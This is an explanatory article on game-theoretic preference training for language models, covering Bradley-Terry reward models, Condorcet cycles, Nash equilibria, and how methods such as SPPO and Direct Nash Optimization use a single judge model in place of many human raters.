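# One learned judge in place of many human raters in game-theoretic preference training

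## Why disagreement among raters led to a game

Large language models first learn to predict text, and most developers then train them further on people's judgements of their answers. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting dataset as a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. It also cautions that these labels are not ground truth in the way that solutions to mathematical problems are. Raters work under instructions, within a culture and under time pressure, and two reasonable raters may disagree about the same pair.

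Around 2024, several research groups proposed treating preference training as a game between two language models, in which each model's payoff is the chance that its answer is preferred to the other's. One of their arguments was that raters disagree, and a single score for each answer cannot represent that disagreement. Yet some of the best-known of these methods take their comparisons from one model instead of many people.

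### One score for each answer

The standard method, which the game was meant to improve on, goes through a reward model: a second neural network that reads a prompt and one answer and outputs a number. Developers fit it to the comparisons with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two answers, r is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of about 0.69 gives about 67 per cent, and a lead of about 1.39 gives about 80 per cent. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the fitting as logistic regression on score differences. It treats the formula as an approximation that is useful because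 it gives a simple quantity to minimise, and warns that it does not capture every source of variation in preference.

Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The language model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers.

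### When majorities go round in a circle

Scores place all answers on one line. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majority opinion need not be so orderly. Suppose that raters compare three answers and fall into three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
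| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each rater here has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority.

No set of scores fits these preferences. The reward model gives A a two-thirds chance of beating B only if A scores 0.69 higher, and the same gap is needed between B and C. A then scores 1.39 higher than C, so the formula predicts that 80 per cent of raters choose A over C, when in fact a third do. If the data cover the three pairs equally, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, although two thirds of the raters prefer the same answer in each pair.

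Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use the same three groups in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They prove that, leaving ties aside, the answers can be scored in a way that agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. For this, the majority's choice only has to score higher, by any margin. The Bradley-Terry formula also ties the margin to the size of the majority, so it can misstate that size even when there is no cycle.

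How often cycles arise is less settled. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, cycles appeared in about 6 per cent of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings of three answers. They also prove that, with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that each rater draws a ranking independently at random, from a distribution in which no answer is better than another by more than a fixed factor. That assumption may not hold when one answer is plainly wrong, and cycles seem to be rare in real elections.

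*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) demonstrated this limit on four datasets built so that preferences among qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness ran in a circle. Bradley-Terry reward models got between 50 and 63 per cent of the comparisons right, and a model designed for pairwise preferences got all of them right. A model that gives each answer a single score could not have done much better, because any ranking of three answers satisfies at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle. Because the datasets were cyclic by design, the result shows what each type of model can represent but doesn't show how often ordinary raters produce cycles.

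Even when preferences contain no cycle, a score can serve a divided population badly. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) describe two options, each preferred by half the raters. If a small fitting error gives one option a slightly higher score, a policy that maximises the score will pick that option almost every time, leaving half the raters unsatisfied.

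### The preference function and the game

The alternative is to drop the scores and work with the preference probabilities directly. A preference function takes a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and returns P(y ≻ y′ | x). The only constraint is that P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) add up to one. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest thinking of the output as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers y to y′. On that reading, a value of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the population would choose y.

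The definition extends from answers to policies. Draw one answer from policy π and one from policy π′, look up the preference probability, and average over many draws and prompts. The result, P(π ≻ π′), is how often π beats π′. Now let two players each choose a policy. The first player's payoff is P(π ≻ π′) and the second player's is one minus that, so the payoffs always sum to one, which makes this a constant-sum game. Its solution is

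π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

or, in words, the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. When both players use π*, neither can gain by switching, and that is what defines a Nash equilibrium. The game treats the players alike, so the worst result of π* is exactly one half: no other policy beats it more than half the time. Social choice theorists know such a policy as a von Neumann winner or minimax winner. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, cycles or no cycles.

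In the table of three groups, the equilibrium gives each answer a probability of one third. A ties with itself, beats B two thirds of the time and beats C one third of the time, so its average win rate against this mixture is one half. The same is true of B and C. A policy that always answered A would lose to C two times in three. A language model can easily play such a mixture because it already samples its answers at random.

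Liu and colleagues prove that, ties aside, the equilibrium is a single answer rather than a mix exactly when one answer beats each of the others by a majority. With only two options, a 51 to 49 split is enough for the equilibrium to choose the majority's answer every time. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, call the objective of a guarantee against the worst opponent intrinsically more pessimistic than reward maximisation, and doubt that it always suits the training of generative models.

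### Three types of rater, worked through

Munos and colleagues use a small example to argue that the equilibrium suits a divided population better than the highest score does. The example has three answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and three types of rater. Each type has one firm preference and chooses either answer half the time in every other comparison. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, Type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and Type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each, where ε is a small number.

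The vote share of y₂ against y₁ comes from all of Type 1 and half of everybody else: (1/3 − ε) + ½(2/3 + ε) = 2/3 − ε/2. The same sum gives the other pairs. Setting ε to 1/30 makes the three types 30, 35 and 35 per cent of the population and gives round figures:

| Comparison | Vote share | With ε = 1/30 |
|---|---|---|
| y₂ over y₁ | 2/3 − ε/2 | 65% |
| y₁ over y₃ | 2/3 + ε/4 | 67.5% |
| y₃ over y₂ | 2/3 + ε/4 | 67.5% |

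The majorities form a cycle. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained equally often on all pairs ranks the answers by their average win rate against the others, which is 51.25 per cent for y₁, 50 per cent for y₃ and 48.75 per cent for y₂. A policy that only maximises the model's score therefore always gives y₁, even though 65 per cent of the raters would choose y₂ over it. If ε drops just below zero, the policy switches to always giving y₂.

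The Nash equilibrium gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ a probability of 1/3 − ε, or 35, 35 and 30 per cent in the numerical example. Against this mixture, y₁ wins with probability 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.675 = 0.5, as equilibrium requires. The equilibrium probabilities change smoothly as the population changes. Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is more aligned with the diversity of human preferences than the single answer.

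The contrast is sharper here than in real training, where the penalty for straying from the starting model leaves some probability on the other answers. The equilibrium is the mixture that is hardest to beat. Its probabilities match the shares of the three types, but it is not proportional representation, because the probability that equals Type 1's share belongs to y₃, an answer to which Type 1 is indifferent. When Type 1 shrinks, its favoured y₂ gains probability and y₃ loses it. This happens because y₃ is useful in the mixture for beating y₂, which matters less once y₂'s majority over y₁ has narrowed.

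### Three reasons that are easy to run together

Disagreement between people is only one of the reasons researchers give for the game. Swamy and colleagues explain it in terms of transitivity, the property that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They argue that even if each person's preferences are transitive, the combined preferences of a population of raters are unlikely to be. Koriyama and Liang add that, apart from cycles, preferences may vary across annotators in ways that one shared reward cannot always summarise.

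A single person's preferences can also be inconsistent. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1969 that people can contradict themselves because they weigh different considerations in different choices. For example, a reader might overlook one extra factual error if the prose is livelier, but not two. If answer A is dull and has no errors, B is livelier and has one, and C is the liveliest and has two, this reader prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) draw much of their motivation from Tversky's finding in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, which introduced the method known as SPPO. Munos and colleagues are more cautious and describe intransitivity in individuals as a longstanding subject of research.

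A model that reads both answers together may also predict raters' labels more accurately than one that scores each answer alone, and Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Munos and colleagues as evidence that it does. Two models with 3 billion parameters each learned from 92,820 comparisons of summaries. On the test set, the pairwise model reached a peak accuracy of about 0.78 and the reward model about 0.76. The gap is small and comes from one task, and the test set held only high-confidence data, where disagreement between raters probably matters least. Munos and colleagues also argue that if the Bradley-Terry formula does not fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which policy wrote the answers that raters compared, whereas an ideal pairwise model would not depend on that policy.

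Of the reasons for using a game, only disagreement between people requires a population of raters. Tversky's argument would justify the game even for a single rater whose preferences are inconsistent, and a more accurate pairwise model would be worth having even if all raters agreed. A method that uses a single source of preferences can therefore have good reasons to use the game, but further evidence is needed to show that it has dealt with disagreement among raters.

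### A judge in the raters' place

A training method's preference oracle is its source of preferences. The oracle can be people or a judge model, which reads a prompt and two answers and returns a verdict or a probability. The judge can be a model that developers trained on earlier comparisons or a general language model that they prompt to compare answers.

Munos and colleagues used models of both sorts. For training, they gave a language model an instruction that began "You are an expert summary rater" and had it choose the better of two summaries. They converted its output into a number between 0 and 1, then trained the model on human labels. To evaluate the finished policies, they gave the same instruction to a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, though they acknowledged that human preferences would have been ideal. The instruction is to judge as one expert, not to estimate what share of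 people would prefer each summary.

Later papers define the judge as either a human or a model. Wu and colleagues define the preference oracle as "either a human annotator or a language model". The oracle returns 1 or 0 for each pair, and the preference function is the expected value of that output. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, likewise allow for "some human or AI annotator" and treat the distinction between human and AI feedback as out of scope. In their SPPO experiments, Wu and colleagues used PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4.

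Replacing many human raters with one model does not affect the minimax theorem, which requires only that the two probabilities for each pair add up to one. It does change what the probabilities mean. If the oracle is a person drawn at random for each question, an average verdict of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the population prefers y. If the oracle is one prompted model, the average is taken over that model's own randomness, and 0.7 measures the strength of that model's preference for y.

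A model trained on labels from many people falls between the two. Munos and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a perfect fit, such a model would return exactly the probability that a random human prefers y. Real judges learn from limited data and fit it imperfectly, and some were never trained on a defined group of raters. The game still has a Nash equilibrium under any of these judges, and no other policy beats it more than half the time according to that judge, but it is unclear whose preferences the equilibrium represents.

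## What the published methods ask, and which judge they ask

The definition of the game doesn't specify the preference oracle, so researchers have to choose a judge for training and decide how its replies enter the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) do this differently, and each paper's description of its experiments shows how much information about a population of raters the process could preserve.

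### SPPO step by step

SPPO starts from an older algorithm for solving games, known as multiplicative weights, which Wu and colleagues take from work that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1999. It runs in rounds. In round t the policy πₜ plays against itself, and the next policy is

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ | x))

Here P(y ≻ πₜ | x) is the chance that answer y beats an answer drawn from the current policy, and η sets the size of the step. The update shifts probability from answers that lose often to answers that win often. Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies over T rounds approaches the Nash equilibrium, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof assumes that training finds the exact update in every round and that η is set smaller when more rounds are planned.

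A language model can produce far too many answers for anyone to apply this rule to each of them, so SPPO works with a sample. One round of the published experiments goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes five answers to each of about 20,000 prompts.
2. PairRM, the judge, compares the five answers with one another. For each pair it returns a number s, which is positive if the first answer looks stronger. The formula P = eˢ / (1 + eˢ) turns s into a probability.
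3. Each answer's five probabilities are averaged to estimate its win rate. The comparison of an answer with itself counts as one half.
4. Only two of the five answers stay in the training data: the one with the highest average s and the one with the lowest.
5. Training adjusts the policy to reduce the loss on those two answers.

The loss for an answer y is a squared error:

( log [π(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)] − η (P̂(y) − ½) )²

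The first term measures how much more likely the answer has become since the start of the round, and P̂(y) is its estimated win rate. Suppose PairRM gives an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of beating the other four. Including 0.5 for the comparison with itself, the average is 0.7, which is the win rate. The loss is then smallest when the logarithm of the answer's probability has risen by 0.2η. For an answer with a win rate of 0.3, the loss is smallest when the logarithm has fallen by 0.2η, and for one with a win rate of 0.5, when it has not changed.

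This loss function keeps some information about margins, which a record of wins and losses would omit. If PairRM's probabilities were the vote shares of a population, a 55 per cent majority would move the policy less than a 90 per cent majority.

The experiments do not closely match the theorem, however. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds with η set to 1,000, and they evaluated the policy from each round, not the average over rounds. At that setting, the training target for an answer with a win rate of 0.7 is a rise of 200 in log-probability, which would make the answer e²⁰⁰ times as likely. One pass over the prompts at a small learning rate presumably produces only part of that rise.

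The ½ in the loss is also an approximation, used in place of a normalising term that would take many more queries to estimate. Wu and colleagues derive it by assuming that every comparison is either a certain win or a certain loss, with equal chance of each. Because win rates against the current policy always average one half, the true term is at least η/2, with equality only if all answers have the same win rate.

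Wu and colleagues also offer a justification that doesn't depend on this assumption. They show that the loss closely resembles a policy gradient method, the ordinary kind of reinforcement learning, in which any constant can serve as the baseline. On this reading, the win rate is a reward supplied by PairRM, and the standard of comparison changes with the policy.

SPPO's choice of which two answers to keep can conflict with the estimated win rates. Suppose answer A loses to three of the others with s = −1, which gives it a 27 per cent chance of winning each time, and beats the fourth with s = 6, which is close to certainty. The three tie with one another, and each beats the fourth with s = 1. Then A has the highest average s, 0.6 against 0.4, so SPPO keeps it as the winner. But A's estimated win rate is only 46 per cent, so minimising the loss makes A less likely. These numbers are invented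 and such cases may be rare, but they show that averaging s gives extra weight to lopsided victories, which counting votes would not.

Wu and colleagues also used PairRM's win rate on held-out prompts to choose hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that training doesn't adjust), both for their own method and for its rivals. In some tests, the finished policy generated 16 answers and PairRM picked the one to submit. PairRM also served as an evaluator, although the main benchmarks used GPT-4 models or questions with known answers.

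### What PairRM can know about raters

PairRM builds on the language model DeBERTa-V3 and reads the prompt and both answers together. Wu and colleagues point out that s for A against B plus s for B against C can differ from s for A against C. This lets PairRM express patterns that a single score per answer rules out, and they conclude that it "indeed models the general preference". That is a fair description of the model's form, but only people's votes could show whether its departures from a single score match those of any group of people.

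Wu and colleagues describe PairRM as "trained on high-quality human-preference datasets", without naming the datasets or giving the number of people who labelled each pair. The phrase deserves some caution, because preference datasets can contain labels from models. For example, SPPO takes its prompts from UltraFeedback, whose preference annotations Rosset and colleagues describe as the work of GPT-4-Turbo. SPPO uses only the prompts. But if PairRM itself had been trained on labels of that kind, GPT-4's preferences would reach SPPO indirectly, and Wu and colleagues' statement that they used no supervision from GPT-4 would need a qualification.

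Even if every label came from a person, SPPO could not use PairRM to predict a particular rater's preference, because PairRM takes only a prompt and two answers as input. At best, a split among raters appears as a probability near one half. PairRM's output cannot show that the same people were in the minority on 50 different prompts.

Some evidence also suggests that PairRM's probabilities are a poor guide to how evenly matched two answers are. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of the paired answers that SPPO keeps for training. It used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. PairRM gave extreme win rates to some pairs with a similarity above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. SPPO then trains the policy to separate answers that differ very little.

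Their remedy is to pull the win rate towards one half when the answers are alike:

P̂_c = ½ + (1 − S)(P̂ − ½)

where S is the similarity. With S = 0.9, a win rate of 0.9 shrinks to 0.54. Chen and colleagues prove that the two corrected probabilities for a pair still add up to one, so the game keeps its constant sum and still has an equilibrium. It is the equilibrium of the corrected game, though, and PairRM remains the only source of preferences in it.

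Chen and colleagues compared PairRM with another model's measure of similarity, not with raters' vote shares, so their finding is more a warning about PairRM than a measurement of its error. Most embedding models would score two medical answers that differ only in the dose as nearly identical. Doctors might agree unanimously on which is right, and the correction would treat that agreement as noise. For most near-duplicates, however, an even split among raters seems more likely.

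### Direct Nash Optimization on paper and in practice

Rosset and colleagues present two algorithms under the name DNO. The theoretical one has access to the exact preference function. In each round it computes r(y), the win rate of every answer y against the current policy. It then trains the next policy to predict σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) for a pair of answers. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, this value is at most σ(1), or about 73 per cent, even when y₁ beats everything and y₂ loses to everything.

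The convergence guarantee for this algorithm applies to an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds, which Rosset and colleagues say is unrealistic to deploy. They rely instead on a second result, that each exact update produces a policy that beats its predecessor under the preference function. This doesn't guarantee overall progress, because if preferences are cyclic, every policy can beat the one before it while training returns to where it began. Rosset and colleagues suggest that in practice one can keep whichever policy does best on validation data.

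The practical algorithm replaces the preference function with GPT-4-Turbo. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model called Orca-2.5, writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo writes a sixth, the gold response. A simple filter automatically marks a policy answer as a loser if it keeps repeating itself. GPT-4-Turbo then receives all six answers in a single query, with instructions to score each from 0 to 6 and justify each score in up to 100 words.

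The scores follow an additive rubric. An answer earns its first point for being recognisable as an answer, and further points for relevance and for how much of the question it covers. To earn the fifth point, it must be entirely correct and succinct. To earn the sixth, it must also have no unnecessary words, fit the user's question closely and reflect expert knowledge.

Rosset and colleagues build training pairs from these scores. The better answer in a pair must score 5 or 6, and the worse one must score at least two points less. If the better answer came from the policy, a lead of one point is enough, because GPT-4-Turbo's own answers rarely scored below 5. Each pair then enters the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model:

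−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / πₜ(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / πₜ(y⁻ | x)] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and β is a constant. The formula doesn't include a win rate or a score, so a pair with scores of 6 and 4 counts as much as one with scores of 6 and 1.

The theoretical algorithm would aim for 73 per cent at most, but this loss treats every retained pair as a certain win. Rosset and colleagues explain that exact preference probabilities can't be expected in practice. They also show that multiplying the win rates and η by the same constant brings the targets closer to certainty without changing the ideal update. Discarding close pairs means the constant doesn't have to be very large. In a small test on UltraFeedback, training on the 42,000 pairs with a clear margin gave a slightly better policy than training on all 63,000, according to a GPT-4-Turbo evaluator.

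This filter drops pairs that GPT-4-Turbo scores closely, which may well include many on which a divided population would split. The remaining pairs enter the data as if everyone agreed on them, but a wide gap in one model's scores does not mean that people agree. The rubric also builds in answers to some questions on which people differ. For instance, it rewards brevity, so the data cannot reflect the preference of a reader who would rather have a long and patient explanation.

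### Is a side-by-side rating a general preference?

Rosset and colleagues describe GPT-4-Turbo in this role as "a best-effort general preference model" because it compares several answers side by side and separates them along meaningful dimensions of quality. But it outputs only one number per answer. The six scores within a query rank the answers, possibly with ties, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Wu and colleagues also note that the practical version of DNO relies on numerical scores from GPT-4 and uses the DPO loss instead of the one Rosset and colleagues derived.

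Side-by-side rating still differs from scoring each answer alone, because the score can depend on the other answers in the query. Rosset and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence of this. They also trained a variant of DNO that used only the pairs in which the gold response won. In the third batch of prompts, the gold responses averaged 4.87 points when they were rated alongside that variant's answers and 4.59 points alongside those of the full method. If both runs used the same prompts at that stage, as the design suggests, then GPT-4-Turbo scored the same gold responses differently depending on which answers were rated with them.

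Rosset and colleagues noticed a related drift within the full method. The average score of the gold responses fell from 4.99 in the first batch to 4.62 and then 4.59 as the policy improved, and they were not sure whether this was harmless. Because the prompts changed from batch to batch, the drift alone is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two runs. Together, the figures suggest that the ratings are partly relative, which makes them closer to pairwise judgements than ordinary scores are, but still not equivalent to asking about each pair.

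GPT-4-Turbo's influence as an author declined during training. In the first batch, a gold response beat the policy's answer in about half of the new training pairs. By the third batch that share had fallen to about 14 per cent, and the policy's answer beat the gold response in 64 per cent of the pairs. By then the policy was learning mostly from its own text, but GPT-4-Turbo still judged which of that text was good.

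GPT-4-Turbo is also used in the evaluation on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts. It both writes the answers that the trained policy has to beat and judges the comparison. According to Rosset and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo has to predict which of two answers humans would prefer, and the benchmark weights its reply by the probabilities it assigns to each option. The evaluation therefore comes closer to asking for a vote share than the training did.

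### Other methods and their oracles

Some methods don't fit the pattern of SPPO and DNO. Munos and colleagues introduced Nash-MD, in which the policy plays against a blend of itself and the starting model. They trained their preference model on human labels, so its link to a group of raters is more direct. Wu and colleagues note that Swamy and colleagues tested their self-play method on robotic and game tasks, not on fine-tuning language models. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which Rosset and colleagues call very similar to DNO in practice, uses the policy itself as the judge.

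| Method | Oracle during training | Basis of its verdicts | What enters the loss | Main evaluation judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | A pairwise preference model | People's comparisons of summaries | Probability | PaLM 2 Large |
| SPPO | PairRM | Described as human-preference datasets | Win rate averaged over five answers | GPT-4 models |
| DNO, practical version | GPT-4-Turbo | A written six-point rubric | Win or loss | GPT-4-Turbo |
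| Self-Rewarding Language Models | The policy itself | Its own ratings | Win or loss | GPT-4 models |
| S-SPPO | PairRM | As for SPPO | Win rate, pulled towards one half for similar answers | GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo |

Every method in the table uses a single model as the judge. Only Nash-MD and the two methods that use PairRM pass on a graded preference, while the rest pass on only a win or a loss. Whether a win-or-loss verdict matters depends on where it comes from, as a later method illustrates.

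In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the game from two players to many. Their initial loss contains preference probabilities, which are hard to compute, so they replace it with one that needs only a winner and a loser. They prove that the two losses differ by a constant that does not depend on the policy. The proof treats each verdict as a random draw in which y beats y′ with probability p, the oracle's probability of preferring y. The training target is +1/(2η) when y wins and −1/(2η) when it loses, so the average target is (2p − 1)/(2η). Averaging over many verdicts therefore recovers the margin of preference, which a single verdict does not show.

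This works well if each verdict comes from a person drawn at random. If 60 per cent of raters prefer y, the average target is 0.2 × 1/(2η). A judge model that chooses y every time it is given the pair would make the target 1/(2η), which is five times as large.

Methods with many players can also rely on a single judge. Wu, Huang and colleagues prove their guarantees for the case where all players share one preference oracle, and their main algorithm uses earlier versions of the same policy as opponents. They also describe an extension to several sources of preference, but offer no formal guarantee for it. Another variant uses scores from an explicit reward model as additional guidance, although the game was meant to avoid such scores. They defend this by arguing that the scores only supplement the pairwise comparisons.

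Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) make a similar simplification in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, which applies the game to diffusion models that generate images. The target they derive depends on each image's average win rate, which they find difficult to compute exactly. They replace it with a loss that uses only the preferred and the rejected image in each pair. They say this encourages the policy to move in the correct direction, but the loss does not reflect how large the majority was.

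Hu and colleagues train on Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of people's choices between images. But their algorithm also needs judgments of new images generated by the previous policy, and the stored choices cannot supply these directly.

### Why researchers settle for one judge

The main practical reason for using a model is probably that the judge has to compare new answers. SPPO and DNO both train on answers the policy has just written, so no existing human labels cover them. SPPO also has 200,000 different pairs to compare in every round, from five answers to each of 20,000 prompts. Asking ten people about each pair, to get even a rough vote share, would take two million judgements.

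A large model is also expensive to use as a judge. In their biggest experiment, Rosset and colleagues ran six rounds with about 100,000 prompts in each. Annotation by GPT-4 cost about $34,000 a round, or some $200,000 in total. Generating the answers cost roughly $6,000 a round, and training cost even less. The expense of annotation explains why they submitted all six answers in a single query instead of querying each of the 15 pairs, a choice they attribute to efficiency. They also mention that annotation errors carry over into later rounds and can be fixed only by going back to the round where they began.

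Wu and colleagues chose PairRM for its balance of accuracy and efficiency. They report that it outperforms most reward models built on language models on one benchmark of pairwise judgements, and does about as well as a reward model with 13 billion parameters. They also wanted a fair comparison with an earlier model from the company Snorkel, so they followed its set-up, which used PairRM. That reason has little to do with raters. Chen and colleagues then followed Wu and colleagues. Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they have let one small judge shape a whole line of experiments.

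Rosset and colleagues put more weight on the quality of the judge. They believe a better annotator leads to a better policy, and they partly credit GPT-4-Turbo for DNO's advantage over Self-Rewarding Language Models. The judge in that earlier work agreed with human labels 65 per cent of the time at first and 80 per cent by the end. Rosset and colleagues had no matching figure for GPT-4-Turbo. An agreement rate measures only how often a judge picks the same answer as the recorded label, and the game also requires a judge that can tell a narrow majority from a wide one.

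For evaluation, Wu and colleagues accept human judgement as the standard but use GPT-4 instead, citing the limited scalability and reproducibility of human judgement. The appeal to reproducibility conflicts somewhat with one of the arguments for the game. Human verdicts are hard to reproduce partly because raters make mistakes and partly because different groups of raters may have different preferences. A single model removes both sources of variation, even though differences in preference are not errors.

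## What one preference function can and cannot carry

A single model used as the preference oracle can preserve disagreement between raters if it is trained to predict the share of raters who prefer one response to another. Even an exact share leaves out some information about the rater population, and the training procedure can lose more.

### How one model can learn a vote share

Developers usually train a preference model by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose that 70 per cent of a population prefers y to y′, and that each label comes from a randomly drawn member. If the model outputs p, its average penalty is

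−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.7. An output of 0.7 costs 0.61 on average, while a confident 0.99 costs 1.39, because the model pays heavily whenever someone from the minority supplies the label. The same calculation works for any share and any pair, and it lies behind the result of Munos and colleagues that an ideal preference model returns the vote share.

They add that with limited data or an imperfect model, the estimate's quality depends on how many labels lie near the pair. A dataset may contain only one label for each pair, in which case the model can learn a share of 0.7 only by generalising across similar pairs.

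*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) defines the target of this training as the conditional preference distribution, meaning the preferences that the data imply for each prompt and pair of responses. These are the preferences of whoever supplied the labels, so if young raters label most of the questions about music, the model converges on young people's opinions there, however many labels the developers collect.

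If the panel is representative, though, the case for a single model is strong. The game's payoff is an average of preference probabilities, so it depends on the raters only through their vote shares. A model that returned the exact shares would therefore produce the same equilibrium as polling the whole population on every pair. It would preserve the majority cycles and the size of each majority.

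A single score per answer cannot, in general, reproduce the share of raters who prefer one answer to another, even when every rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a mixture of Bradley-Terry raters is not a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half the raters score A three points above B and B three points above C, while the other half are indifferent among the three. Then about 73 per cent choose A over B, and the same share choose B over C. Scores that fit those two shares would predict that 88 per cent choose A over C, but the true figure is 75 per cent. A pairwise model can represent all three shares.

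Shirali and colleagues also examined how much fitted scores depend on which answers appear in the data, a weakness that vote shares don't have. They used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated the preferences of three political groups. For 306 questions, changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons changed the ranking produced by a single set of scores. In 136 cases, it changed the top option.

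### Different populations, identical shares

Because the game uses only vote shares, two populations with the same shares have the same equilibrium, even if a sensible developer would treat them differently.

Take a pair on which the vote is even. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that would produce it. In the first, all raters are alike and each chooses at random. In the second, half the raters always choose y and half always choose y′. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice and people toss a coin. Anonymous labels look the same in all three cases. Saravanan and colleagues point out that further questions could tell them apart:

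| Population | Vote share of y | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Raters who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alike, but inconsistent | 50% | 50% | 50% | None |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 50% | Never | None |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | All |

They measure lasting disagreement by the variance, across raters, of each rater's average choice, counting y as +1 and y′ as −1. The difference between the third and fourth columns equals half this variance. The variance is 1 for the two firm camps and 0 for the other populations.

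The problem also arises when votes are uneven. If y has a vote share of 70 per cent, the variance can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.84. It is 0 if every rater chooses y seven times in ten, and 0.84 if 70 per cent of raters always choose y and the rest never do. The same share could also arise if 40 per cent firmly prefer y and the other 60 per cent have no preference and split evenly when forced to choose.

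These results assume that raters without a preference choose each answer equally often. Saravanan and colleagues regard that as the most favourable case for forced choices, because a habit such as picking the first answer would also distort the vote share. They tested their theory only on synthetic data built to match its assumptions. With 512 ordinary labels per question, a rule that used only those labels did little better than chance at deciding whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the answer or ask for more information. Adding repeated questions and the option to abstain made it possible to choose correctly among all three.

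When the vote between two answers y and y′ is even, every policy has a payoff of one half in the game, whether it always answers y, always answers y′ or mixes the two. This is harmless if nobody has a preference. If the population is split into two firm camps, always answering y still has a payoff of one half, even though half the population gets the answer it rejects.

Replacing many raters with one judge makes it harder to distinguish a rater's inconsistency from lasting differences between people. Querying the same model again is equivalent to asking the same person again, so it can reveal the model's inconsistency but not those differences.

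### Binary choices do not reveal types of rater

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that looking at many different pairs can fail to recover the camps, even with an unlimited number of raters, if each rater makes only one choice between two answers.

In their model, an answer has known features, such as relevance and style, and each rater gives these features a set of weights, β. The reward is the weighted sum, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns a difference in reward into a probability. Now let half the raters have weights β and the other half exactly the opposite weights, −β. If d is the difference in reward for the first group, the overall vote share is

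½ σ(d) + ½ σ(−d) = ½

because σ(d) and σ(−d) always add up to one. The vote is even on every pair, whatever β is. Raters who care intensely in opposite directions therefore produce the same shares as raters who don't care at all. The same is true within a larger population: replacing some indifferent raters with two equal and opposite camps would not change the vote share on any pair.

A choice among three answers can distinguish opposed camps from indifferent raters. Suppose one feature takes the values +1, 0 and −1 in the three answers, and the camps give it weights of 3 and −3. About 48 per cent of raters would choose each extreme answer, and about 5 per cent would choose the middle one. Indifferent raters would choose each answer a third of the time.

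Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that choices among three or more answers identify the whole distribution of weights, even if each rater chooses only once. The theorem requires the features to vary enough around zero, the answers shown to a rater to be independent of that rater's tastes, and the distribution of weights not to have extremely heavy tails. It also requires rewards to be linear in the features, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave other reward models as an open question.

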